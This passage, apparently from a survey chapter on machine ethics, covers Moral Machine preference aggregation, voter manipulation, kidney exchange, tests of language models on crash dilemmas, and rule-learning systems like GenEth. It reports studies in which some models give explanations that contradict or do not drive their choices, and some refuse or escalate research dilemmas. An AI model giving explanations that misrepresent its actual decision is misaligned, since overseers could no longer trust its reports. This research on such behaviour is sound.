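Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged model on 3,000 test dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's features. They compared the model's choice in each dilemma with the option that won a Borda count across the individual voters' models. Ranking the options with all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they estimated the winner by repeatedly drawing a random voter and then a ranking from that voter's model. The two choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten.

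On their project page, Noothigattu and colleagues claim that the system would probably make the same decision as it would by asking all 1.3 million voters and aggregating their opinions. The evaluation does not support so strong a claim, because it compares the averaged model with the learned models of voters, not with the voters' own answers. They acknowledge in the paper that nobody knows what the actual voters would collectively choose. The percentages therefore measure the error from merging the models and exclude any error from learning them badly.

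That earlier loss could be large, because the average voter made fewer comparisons than there are weights to learn. In simulations with 20 features, the group choice was right 74.6% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 88.2% of the time when each made 100. Those simulations had only 20 voters, and a variant with 40 did somewhat better, so errors may cancel out more fully among a million voters. They would not cancel if they all ran in the same direction, for example because the website's pictures drew everyone's attention to the same features.

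The paper also suggests summarising the population with a small number of models instead of one. In the driving case, two models would preserve the disagreement between the groups. But the theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### How a minority fares

A system can have a high match rate and still treat a minority poorly, because a group that is usually outvoted has little effect on the benchmark. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how often averaging produces the choice a minority prefers. They assume there are two groups and that everyone within a group agrees, and they scale each group's weights to the same length. The two sets of weights then differ only in direction, and the angle between them determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, the groups disagree on half of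 all pairs of options.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, even if everyone answers honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. The following percentages come from applying their formula to minorities of two sizes.

| Pairs of options in dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
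| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% (angle of 30°) | 19.6% | 39.8% |
| 50% (angle of 90°) | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 83% (angle of 150°) | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The minority gets almost exactly its share when the groups mostly agree, but it does badly when their values are nearly opposite, which is when it has the most at stake.

Proportionality is a demanding standard, though. If the two groups voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would lose every dispute. Averaging gives the minority more influence, and in the driving case it avoids the option the minority likes least. Whether a group deserves a proportional share also depends on what it wants. Few people would think it unfair if a minority that wanted cars to sacrifice homeless people never got its way.

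### Voters who exaggerate

People who expect a car to act on their answers have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the majority in the driving case learns the minority's weights and reports 0, −6.33, −9.33 instead of its true −4, −5, −8. This report, which claims no concern for the passenger, shifts the average to the majority's true weights, and the car chooses B. If the majority is honest, the minority could report −19, 0, −3, which shifts the average to its own true weights of −10, −3, −6, and the car chooses A.

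The minority's false report is about 1.6 times as long as its true list of weights, so a limit on length would block it. Feffer and colleagues' model has such a limit because every report in it has the same length. The majority can still move the average to its own true preferences, whatever the minority reports. The minority can turn the average away from the direction the majority reports by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 40% minority, that is about 42 degrees.

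They then look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group settles on one report and neither could do better by changing it. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. None exists if the groups are close in size and nearly opposed. With a 40% minority, there is no equilibrium only if the groups disagree about at least 77% of all pairs. Real groups probably disagree less than that, if only because nearly everyone prefers fewer deaths, so the majority is more likely to have complete control.

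The model gives voters more power than the Moral Machine's visitors had. Visitors clicked on pictures and could not enter weights, and few could have known what everyone else wanted. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group would not need to conspire if each knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. The incentive to manipulate the result would become serious if a regulator announced that a public poll would set the weights for every car on the road. Fioravanti and colleagues leave manipulation to future research and also note the risk that some people will vote several times.

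### Medians and random voters

An alternative is to use the median of each weight instead of the mean. No single voter can gain by lying under this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. But with only two groups, the median is always the majority's weight. In the driving case, the medians are −4, −5 and −8, so the car chooses B. The minority would lose every other dispute too, even if everyone were honest.

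Another is random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and adopts that person's preferences for everyone. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is drawn, and a false report could then produce an outcome the voter likes less. The minority also gets its way in proportion to its size, on average. In the driving case, the car would choose B with 60% probability, A with 40%, and never C.

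Feffer and colleagues report the standard objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". A single draw for the whole fleet would give one group its way in every crash until the next draw. A new draw for each crash would share out the decisions more evenly, but two cars could treat pedestrians in identical situations differently, and the injured person's family would learn that a lottery had decided the outcome.

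Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better voting rule alone cannot reconcile conflicting values, and that people may also need ways to debate them. Such debate is possible when a public body sets the weights years before a crash. Through debate, people may also discover that they disagree about facts, such as how dangerous it is to swerve into a cycle lane. Averaging their weights would not reveal this.

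### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but is not a match. A kidney exchange finds groups of such pairs whose donors can be swapped, so that each patient gets a compatible kidney. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie, and a conventional algorithm does not use moral considerations to choose among them.

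In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgements to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers estimated a weight for each type. The ratio of two types' weights roughly matches the odds that a random person would prefer one to the other, so if people favour type 1 over type 2 nine times out of ten, type 1 has nine times the weight. The algorithm first maximises the number of transplants, then picks the tied set whose patients have the highest total weight.

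This is a lexicographic ranking in which the number of transplants comes first and the learned model second. Public preferences can therefore determine which patients receive a kidney, but can never reduce the number who do. They have a much smaller role than in the voting system for cars, where the learned weights alone determine any choice the law does not settle.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to adding up the weights. If 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much to society, because the 90% measures how widely people agree. In an invented example, two sets of swaps tie. One would treat patients with weights of 9 and 1, and the other would treat two patients with weights of 4 each. The algorithm picks the first set because its weights add up to 10 rather than 8. But the workers compared individual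 patients, so we can't tell from their answers which pair they would rather treat. Asking people about whole sets of patients would address this directly, though there are far more possible sets than types of patient.

An exchange also has to decide whose answers count. The kidney study surveyed online workers, most of whom presumably had no connection with transplants. In the food-donation project in Pittsburgh, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Noothigattu and colleagues consider them well informed, but they also had a stake in the outcome, so they had more reason to exaggerate than visitors to the Moral Machine website did.

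### Whether public preference confers authority

Even a fair and accurate summary of public opinion might not justify acting on it. The philosopher John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attacks the Moral Machine project on these grounds. He reconstructs its argument in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Claim that these preferences are popular, and persuade owners and manufacturers that they are the best solutions.
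3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral licence for the preferences.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths would save the occupants.

Harris argues that the project fails at all four steps. The third step matters most morally, because agreement among survey respondents shows only what those respondents think. The person the car hits may not have answered the survey and may have disagreed with the result.

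He also accuses the project of reckless assumptions about the law, and discusses two English cases on killing from necessity, neither of which depended on what most people would have preferred. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him. In 2000, the Court of Appeal accepted necessity as a defence for an operation to separate conjoined twins, but said its judgment applied only to that case.

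The Moral Machine's researchers have answered objections of this kind by saying that policy experts should settle the ethical trade-offs, not a referendum, but that the experts should know what the public thinks. If the experts cannot agree, public preferences might break the tie. If they decide against the public, they need to prepare for resistance and explain their decision. On this account, the survey results are evidence for policymakers and do not authorize any policy, so the third step in the reconstruction misdescribes the survey's purpose.

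The reply works better for the survey than for the voting system, which shares three authors with the survey. In the voting system, the car acts on the aggregated preferences, and no expert reviews the particular choice. Noothigattu and colleagues restrict the system to dilemmas that the law leaves open, and they hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, with the societal choice as a fallback. If a legislature approved the system on those terms, the system would have some authority, but that authority would come from the legislature.

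The two-group example shows another problem with relying on public preference alone. The same voters choose B under plurality and Borda, and C under averaging and antiplurality. Anyone who uses public agreement to justify one of these manoeuvres first has to explain why one method of counting expresses the public's will and another doesn't, and the voters' answers about crashes cannot settle that.

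In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) seek a middle position on how to use the Moral Machine data. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for a method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Applied to a whole society, the method would treat the survey results as judgements to test against principles. A widespread preference for saving executives could then be discarded as a prejudice, while a preference for saving more lives could be kept.

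The practical argument for consulting the public is that people may reject cars whose ethics they dislike. This argument does not depend on the public having moral authority. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* points out that even the best moral program does no good if nobody adopts it. But the risk of rejection gives designers a reason to satisfy the people who buy or ride in the cars. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot opt out of meeting one on the road, so a manufacturer that worried only about refusals could give the passenger's safety more weight than the public as a whole would accept.

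## Language models as judges of moral dilemmas

Fitting a classifier to human judgements requires a survey, and the classifier usually depends on features its builders chose. A designer could skip the survey and ask a general-purpose language model to judge each dilemma as it arises. Software turns the scene into text, the model picks an option, and a controller carries it out. In the invented driving case, the software could list the risks of braking (A), steering into the barrier (B) and steering into the cycle lane (C), then prompt the model for a letter. If the model answered "B", the controller would steer into the barrier.

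Like a general language model, Delphi takes text as input, but its developers trained it for moral judgement on a known collection of human verdicts. A general model learns mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and its developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. It has no short list of moral weights that an engineer could read or correct, but it can respond to facts that a fixed feature list would miss, such as a child seat on a bicycle. To find out what such a model favours, researchers give it thousands of cases and fit weights to its answers.

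### A survey of five models

*Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) tests five models on a dilemma in which a car's brakes fail. The car can swerve into a concrete barrier, endangering its passengers, or stay on course and hit pedestrians. Each group has two, four or six people. None, half or all of them are aged 5 to 29, and none, half or all are female. The risk of death is 20%, 40% or 60% for the passengers and 40%, 60% or 80% for the pedestrians. The pedestrians are crossing either legally or illegally. The scenarios cover all 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 combinations.

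Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini saved the pedestrians in every scenario, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to minimise overall harm, but that can't be right for Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. Both sacrificed the passengers even in the 3,078 scenarios where expected deaths, calculated as group size times risk, were higher for the passengers than for the pedestrians.

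Only GPT-4's answers varied enough for the researchers to estimate a weight for each factor. They used a logistic model in which the probability of saving the passengers is e^U / (1 + e^U), where U is the weighted sum of the factors. Positive weights favour the passengers.

| Factor | Weight for passengers | Weight for pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 0.530 | −0.082 (not significant) |
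| Share aged 5 to 29 | 2.192 | −0.596 |
| Share female | 1.161 | −0.769 |
| Risk of death | 10.178 | −4.984 |
| Expected deaths | 0.239 (not significant) | −0.777 |

The model also has a constant of −10.117 and a weight of 2.662 for how the pedestrians were crossing. Xu and colleagues read the constant as a built-in preference for pedestrians, but by itself it corresponds to a crash involving no people. A realistic scenario is more informative. If six passengers each face a 40% risk of death and four pedestrians each face a 60% risk, both groups have 2.4 expected deaths. If both groups are also half young and half female, the formula gives GPT-4 a 0.2% or 2% chance of saving the passengers, depending on how the pedestrians are crossing. With 3.6 expected deaths in the car and 0.8 on the road, the chance is 15% or 71%.

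Whether the pedestrians cross legally clearly affects the models' choices, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues criticise the models for blaming jaywalkers. But they also describe a decision tree (a set of branching rules) fitted to GPT-4's answers, and there they write that GPT-4 saved the passengers when the pedestrians were law-abiding. They probably reversed the coding in one of these accounts.

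The researchers relied on earlier surveys for data on human choices. GPT-4 and the Moral Machine's visitors both favoured the young, women and, at least to some extent, larger groups. But the visitors only weakly favoured pedestrians over passengers, while all five models did so very strongly. A German car could not lawfully follow GPT-4's preferences on age and gender.

If the weights carried over to the invented case, GPT-4 would choose the barrier over braking more than 95% of the time. This extrapolation is doubtful, since the survey had no groups of one and no pedestrian risks below 40%. It also had no cyclists, so it gives no prediction for option C.

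### Newer models

The models in that survey date from June 2023 to July 2024. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations, including several sizes of Llama 3 and three versions of DeepSeek V3. Most judged 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors affected a model's choices, then calculated the distance from the corresponding human figures:

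D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model and hᵢ is its effect on people.

Larger models' judgements were closer to people's. The distance D was roughly proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Models that reason at length were also closer, especially among small models. Release date made no detectable difference after Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

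A smaller distance from the human figures is not always a moral improvement. Social status is one of the nine factors, so a model that gave it no weight could reduce the distance by acquiring the visitors' preference for executives over homeless people.

Forcing a model to choose can also hide what it would do if it had another option. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick, Moral Machine cases in which they could escalate the decision instead of making it. They escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. At those rates, a car relying on one of these models would need a fallback for most of its dilemmas.

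Some models don't answer. *Act or Escalate?* excluded GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano because of content filters, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports frequent refusals in its first Moral Machine tests. A refusal leaves a car with no option to act on, just as a permissibility filter does when it removes every option.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether more recent models' preferences are transitive (free of cycles). The researchers queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast between 26 January and 18 April 2026. They had to switch off extended reasoning because their method requires the probability of each possible next word. Takemoto's results suggest that the same models might choose differently with reasoning switched on. Models released since April may also choose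 differently.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Classifiers have been criticised for giving verdicts without reasons. A language model can easily give a reason for its choice, but that reason may have little to do with how the model made the choice.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of prompt on 640 short crash dilemmas. One called for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision, and the other for a decision and then an explanation. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

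When the models explained their judgements after making them, the share of consequentialist reasons was 23 percentage points higher than the share of deontological ones. When they reasoned before judging, it was only 5 points higher. On average, the reasoning beforehand was mainly deontological only in dilemmas about gender and social status, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological in general.

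Whether the models decided or reasoned first also affected their choices. In dilemmas with groups of different sizes, the researchers scored these choices from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group). The average was 0.64 when the models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. So an engineer who asks for reasons first to help inspect a decision may also change it.

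The models saved more people while appealing less to consequences, which seems odd. The way reasons were classified may explain part of this. "Treat everyone equally" counts as deontological, but if every life has equal value, five lives outweigh one. Models that gave this reason more often tended to save the larger group.

Across models, reasons given beforehand correlated more strongly with choices than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning reflects how a model decides more faithfully than later explanations do, though they acknowledge they cannot establish causation. The correlation compares whole models, so it also can't show that a particular reason produced a particular choice.

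### When reasons and choices disagree

A model fails most plainly when its explanation contradicts its answer. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) looked for such contradictions in 14 models' responses to 27 trolley problems under ten ethical framings. When the prompt told the models to put the law first, 7% of the explanations contradicted the answer.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stealing a drug to save a life. Language models then rated the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6. These raters placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for humans.

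The models' reasons and choices broadly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often combined high-stage language with choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which reason at length. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning from training without learning the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism", and concede that confirming it would require evidence from inside the models.

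Their measure of mismatch is debatable because it assigns a stage to the choice itself, whereas Kohlberg's scale classifies the reasons people give. Someone can argue for or against stealing the drug at any stage. The judges were also language models with similar training, which could have led them to rate polished moral language too highly.

Both studies give engineers reason to distrust a single explanation, even a sensible one. A better test is to change the detail the model cites. If a model chooses the barrier "because the cyclist was not involved", engineers can rewrite the case so that the cyclist caused the emergency by running a red light. If the model still gives the same reason, or makes the same choice each time they vary the cyclist's role, the explanation was probably not what decided the case. Xu and colleagues' data allow a simple version of this test. They found that Mistral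 Large's explanations tended to favour minimising overall harm, but its choices never responded to the number of people at risk.

### A planner for streets with pedestrians

The studies so far asked only for written answers. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to a simulated car. The software gives the model a written description of the positions, speeds and lanes of everyone nearby. It can add examples of similar past situations, which it finds by comparing distances, speeds and the time left before a collision. The model replies in ordinary language, and a parser converts the reply into one of five actions: carry on, turn left, turn right, accelerate or decelerate. A motion planner then produces a path within the car's physical limits.

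Each test consisted of 50 runs. When one pedestrian crossed the road, the small model Gemma3-1B avoided a collision in 72% of runs without the stored examples and 96% with them. A reinforcement-learning agent trained in the same environment avoided one in 82%. With three pedestrians, the reinforcement-learning agent succeeded in 92% of runs and Gemma in 88%, but the agent's smallest sideways distance from a pedestrian averaged about 3 centimetres, compared with 1.5 metres for Gemma. But the examples reduced Llama 3.2-1B's success rate from 76% to 68%.

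Baimbetova and colleagues also report that a larger model, Gemma3-27B, succeeded in 68% of runs without examples, against 17.7% and 42.8% for two other reinforcement-learning agents. Those agents had never encountered a pedestrian in training, so the comparison measures how well each system handles something new, not whether language models generally drive better. The 96% result still included two collisions in 50 crossings.

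Gemma3-1B took 0.12 seconds per decision on average and 1.26 seconds at most. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres in the average time and almost 18 metres in the maximum. The reinforcement-learning agent needed about a thousandth of a second.

The average response time probably understates how long the language model would take in a sudden emergency. To save time, the planner requests the next decision while the car is still carrying out the last one. The shortest recorded time was 0.06 milliseconds, too short for a language model to write a reply, so some answers were presumably ready in advance. If a pedestrian steps out after the planner has sent its request, the answer will be based on the scene before that happened.

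### A driver guided by Confucian texts

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to give a language model explicit values. A model extracted keywords from 131 Confucian classics, and the researchers condensed the keywords into ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. They built a library of 135 driving situations, each with the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. A model drafted the cases, and people corrected or discarded them.

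At each step, the system retrieves the three stored situations whose traffic most resembles the current scene. It measures resemblance by where the surrounding vehicles are now and where they will be in one second if their speeds stay the same. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the retrieved situations and chooses whether to change lane, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

Bi and colleagues tested the system on a simulated highway, with 200 runs in each of three traffic conditions. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. The table gives success rates in per cent.

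| System | Four lanes, density 2.0 | Five lanes, density 2.5 | Five lanes, density 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Stored cases without the philosophy | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Principles in the prompt, no stored cases | 92.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Non-philosophical cases and an instruction to drive cautiously | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Best earlier system in each condition | 85.0 | 63.5 | 47.0 |

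The philosophy seems to help, though the vehicle moves more slowly relative to other traffic. However, with 200 runs, the five-point gain in the densest traffic could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also fair only if the researchers checked the non-philosophical cases as carefully as the philosophical ones. Listing the principles in the prompt worked almost as well as the full system, so the stored cases may add little once the model has the principles.

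In a separate test, an automated evaluator gave 40 of the system's responses an average of 4.4 out of 5 for conformity with Confucian values. This is weak evidence that those values guided the driving, since the prompt told the model to integrate philosophical wisdom into its reasoning. In one published example, the car is about two seconds behind the vehicle in front, and another vehicle blocks the lane to its left. The model decides to stay in its lane, citing wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. An ordinary rule about following distance would have produced the same action.

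The system took 20 seconds per decision on average, and 5% of decisions took more than 40 seconds. The simulation paused during these delays. At the speed in the published example, a real car would travel more than 400 metres in 20 seconds. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the system is too slow for real-time control.

### Using an answer in a real car

Longer reasoning can improve a model's answer but also delay it. Models that reason at length came closer to human choices in Takemoto's tests and saved the larger group more often in Samway and colleagues' tests. But a car can lose an option within a second, so its designers would probably have to use a small, fast model, even though small models did worst in Takemoto's comparison.

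Small changes in a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to avoid unnecessary lane changes and acceleration raised its success rate from 85.5% to 93.0% in the lightest traffic but lowered it from 67.0% to 55.0% in the densest. Xu and colleagues revised their prompt over five rounds until it produced stable answers, so their results may understate how much a model's choices vary with wording. A manufacturer would need to test the exact text its software generates, including its description of each manoeuvre.

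Updating the model can also change its moral choices, even when the update has another purpose. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after a routine training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. All four saved the larger group more often after this stage. Tülu 3 70B, for example, rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on the scale from 0 to 1. A manufacturer could keep one version for the life of the car and repeat its tests before any replacement. This is difficult when another company hosts the model and may withdraw it.

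Good answers to written dilemmas also don't show that a model can handle one on the road. The crash surveys supply the options and describe the victims, while the two driving systems have to act repeatedly as the traffic changes. But the driving tests measured collision avoidance, and neither included a dilemma in which every action would harm someone. None of the pedestrian planner's five actions combines braking and steering, which might be the least harmful manoeuvre. Baimbetova and colleagues cite earlier work in which persuasive explanations accompanied unsafe trajectories, so engineers need to check the trajectory as well as the reasoning.

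Both driving systems also received accurate positions and speeds from the simulator. A real car would have to generate its description from uncertain sensor readings. An allocation program largely avoids this problem because its facts are already in writing. For a car, a language model could instead help write a planner's rules in advance, when a 20-second delay would not matter.

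## Systems that join learning to explicit rules

People can read and correct a written rule, but someone has to think of it first. A learned classifier doesn't require anyone to write rules in advance, but its builders may be unable to explain its verdicts. To get the advantages of both, some designers build systems that derive moral content from judged cases, corrections or general principles and store it as rules that a person can inspect and change.

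### A rule from ethicists' verdicts

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) present a program that derives a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It works with prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty overrides it. The program infers from the cases when each duty prevails, whereas an ethical policy would require someone to rank the duties in advance.

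Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* uses the example of a care robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can notify an overseer or leave the patient alone. An ethicist scores each action on three duties: minimising harm, maximising benefit and respecting autonomy. Scores are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's.

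The first row of the table is the Andersons' case, with a zero added for benefit. The other two rows are invented to complete the example.

| The medicine | Notify | Do not notify | Ethicist prefers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevents harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | Notify | (2, 0, −2) |
| Gives a small benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Do not notify | (0, −2, 2) |
| Gives a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Notify | (0, 4, −2) |

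Inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples, then looks for a rule that accepts every entry in the last column and rejects its mirror image, in which the signs are reversed. The mirror image of the first entry is (−2, 0, 2), which would mean that leaving the patient alone was right. A rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for some of the numbers in an entry. The program starts with minimums so low that everything passes, then raises them until no mirror image passes. If this also rejects a correct case, the program adds another clause to cover it.

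These three cases are enough to support the rule that the Andersons published for medication reminders. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- its harm score is higher by at least 1;
- its benefit score is higher by at least 3;
- its harm score is lower by no more than 1, its benefit score by no more than 3 and its autonomy score by no more than 1.

In effect, the robot notifies someone when a refusal would cause harm or lose a large benefit, and otherwise respects the refusal. It can justify a choice by citing the clause that applied and the case that clause came from.

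The rule may not settle cases the ethicist never judged. Suppose notifying scores (0, 0, −1) and not notifying scores (−1, 0, 1), so less harm is at stake than in the first row. Notifying passes the first condition and not notifying passes the third, so the two are equally good under the rule. An ethicist who disagreed could add this case and have the program revise the rule.

GenEth also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. In an assisted-driving example, the program began with three features and ended with five. It derived a rule with five clauses from six cases, so the rule was not much shorter than the list of cases.

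To evaluate the rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminders and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to derive the rules, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the rules handle new cases.

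The Andersons put a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version. The robot uses the rule to rank everything it could do next, including charging its battery, so the rule determines what the robot does as well as what it must not do.

The method is for dilemmas that ethicists can agree on. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, which would probably exclude many crash dilemmas.

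### A rule from public answers

GenEth relies on expert review. The Moral Machine draws on the crowd instead, as Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) note in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) combine expert and public judgement in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*. Experts choose the features that may be morally relevant, and researchers write short dilemmas that vary them. The public votes on each dilemma, and inductive logic programming derives a rule from the majority answers. The rule is meant to serve both as a program for a machine and as a policy that people can debate.

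Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system from the same website's data by fitting weights to each voter and then averaging them. The procedure here combines the votes before any learning and produces a short rule instead of 23 weights. It discards the size of each majority, so a dilemma that splits 51 to 49 shapes the rule as much as one that splits 95 to 5.

Awad and colleagues tried the method on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 people. Each dilemma set two pedestrians of one sex against one pedestrian of the other, with one side crossing legally and the other illegally. The pedestrians were all adults in half the dilemmas and all children in the other half. In every dilemma, the majority chose to spare the side crossing legally.

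The program produced a rule with two clauses. Under both, an option may score at most 2 points lower than the alternative on sparing people who cross legally, and at most 1 point lower on sparing the young. One clause adds a condition about women, the other about men. The conditions on age and sex are not needed to fit the answers, because the legality scores differed by 3 points in every dilemma and the legality condition alone separates the chosen options from the rejected ones.

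The extra conditions matter in new cases. Suppose a car must hit either a boy crossing illegally or a man crossing legally. Sparing the man scores 2 points lower on sparing the young, so it fails both clauses. Sparing the boy scores 2 points lower on legality, which the rule only just allows. The car therefore spares the boy, although the rule comes from answers that always favoured legal crossers and from dilemmas that never involved a choice between a child and an adult.

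Awad and colleagues also derive a narrower rule for human readers, but they seem to have made a mistake. Their worked table uses the verdicts of an invented policy, which differ from the public's in four of the 16 dilemmas. The resulting rule accepts the option that the majority rejected in the first dilemma. Applying the same procedure to the majority's actual answers gives a rule that an option must score at least 3 points higher on legality, which amounts to "spare the people crossing legally".

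In the invented driving case, that policy would matter if the pedestrian had stepped out against a red light. The car would then brake (A), because the passenger and the cyclist are acting legally and only braking keeps the risk to each of them at 0.02 or less. But the policy does not account for degrees of risk, and it is based only on choices between pedestrians. Awad and colleagues suggest that it could support sparing a driver over people acting illegally, but this sample of dilemmas did not include that choice.

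As with the original Moral Machine survey, they would use public preferences only when experts cannot agree, ideally drawn from a nationally representative sample. They also concede that the experts' choice of features can be biased and can strongly influence the result.

### Learning reasons from corrections

In GenEth and the public version, people judge the cases before the machine acts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis, instead describes an agent that learns from corrections to its own behaviour.

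The test world has two shores joined by a narrow bridge. The agent has to deliver a package from one shore to the other. People walk around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them in time. The agent can also knock someone off the bridge by colliding with them.

The agent stores its moral knowledge as default rules, which apply unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. For example, one rule links "there is a person in the water" to the obligation to rescue them, and another links "there is a person on the bridge" to the obligation not to push them off. At first the agent may lack the rescue rule and continue its delivery while someone drowns. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it which reason it missed, and it adds the rule. Corrections can also teach it which obligation comes first when it cannot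 meet both.

Separate components make the agent comply with its obligations. A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people by blocking any action that would break it. A neural network learns to carry out rescues through reinforcement learning, because the agent has to find its way to the person and blocking actions is not enough for that. The procedure for deriving obligations from the rules stays fixed throughout. GRACE, a design by Jahn and colleagues that separates moral rules from goals, has a similar structure.

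In the first tests, the agent learned reasons from feedback and met the resulting obligations. The thesis also compares it with an agent trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which receives separate moral and practical rewards. The thesis concludes that the reason-based design is promising, but the experiments exposed limitations in the architecture and the prototype.

The moral judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules. The results therefore show that the agent can learn from a consistent teacher, which is easier than learning from several people who disagree or change their minds.

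An order of reasons can also miss consequences. The thesis describes an agent that puts rescue first and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. The thesis considers this arguably justifiable, but the person pushed is now in the water too. Whether the push helped depends on whether the agent has time to save both, which the order doesn't take into account.

The driving case raises a similar problem. Suppose corrections have taught the car three obligations: to avoid the pedestrian, not to steer at the cyclist and not to crash with a passenger on board. It cannot meet all three, so if the obligation to the passenger has the lowest priority, the car hits the barrier (B). It would still hit the barrier if braking posed a risk of 0.03 to the pedestrian instead of 0.30, unless its designers had specified how much danger creates an obligation.

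### Rules drafted by a language model

Collecting cases and corrections takes time. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) instead uses a language model to draft the rules. The user supplies a planning problem, such as a care robot's tasks, and some general principles, such as beneficence and privacy. The model proposes rules for that situation and explains each one. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and then rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5.

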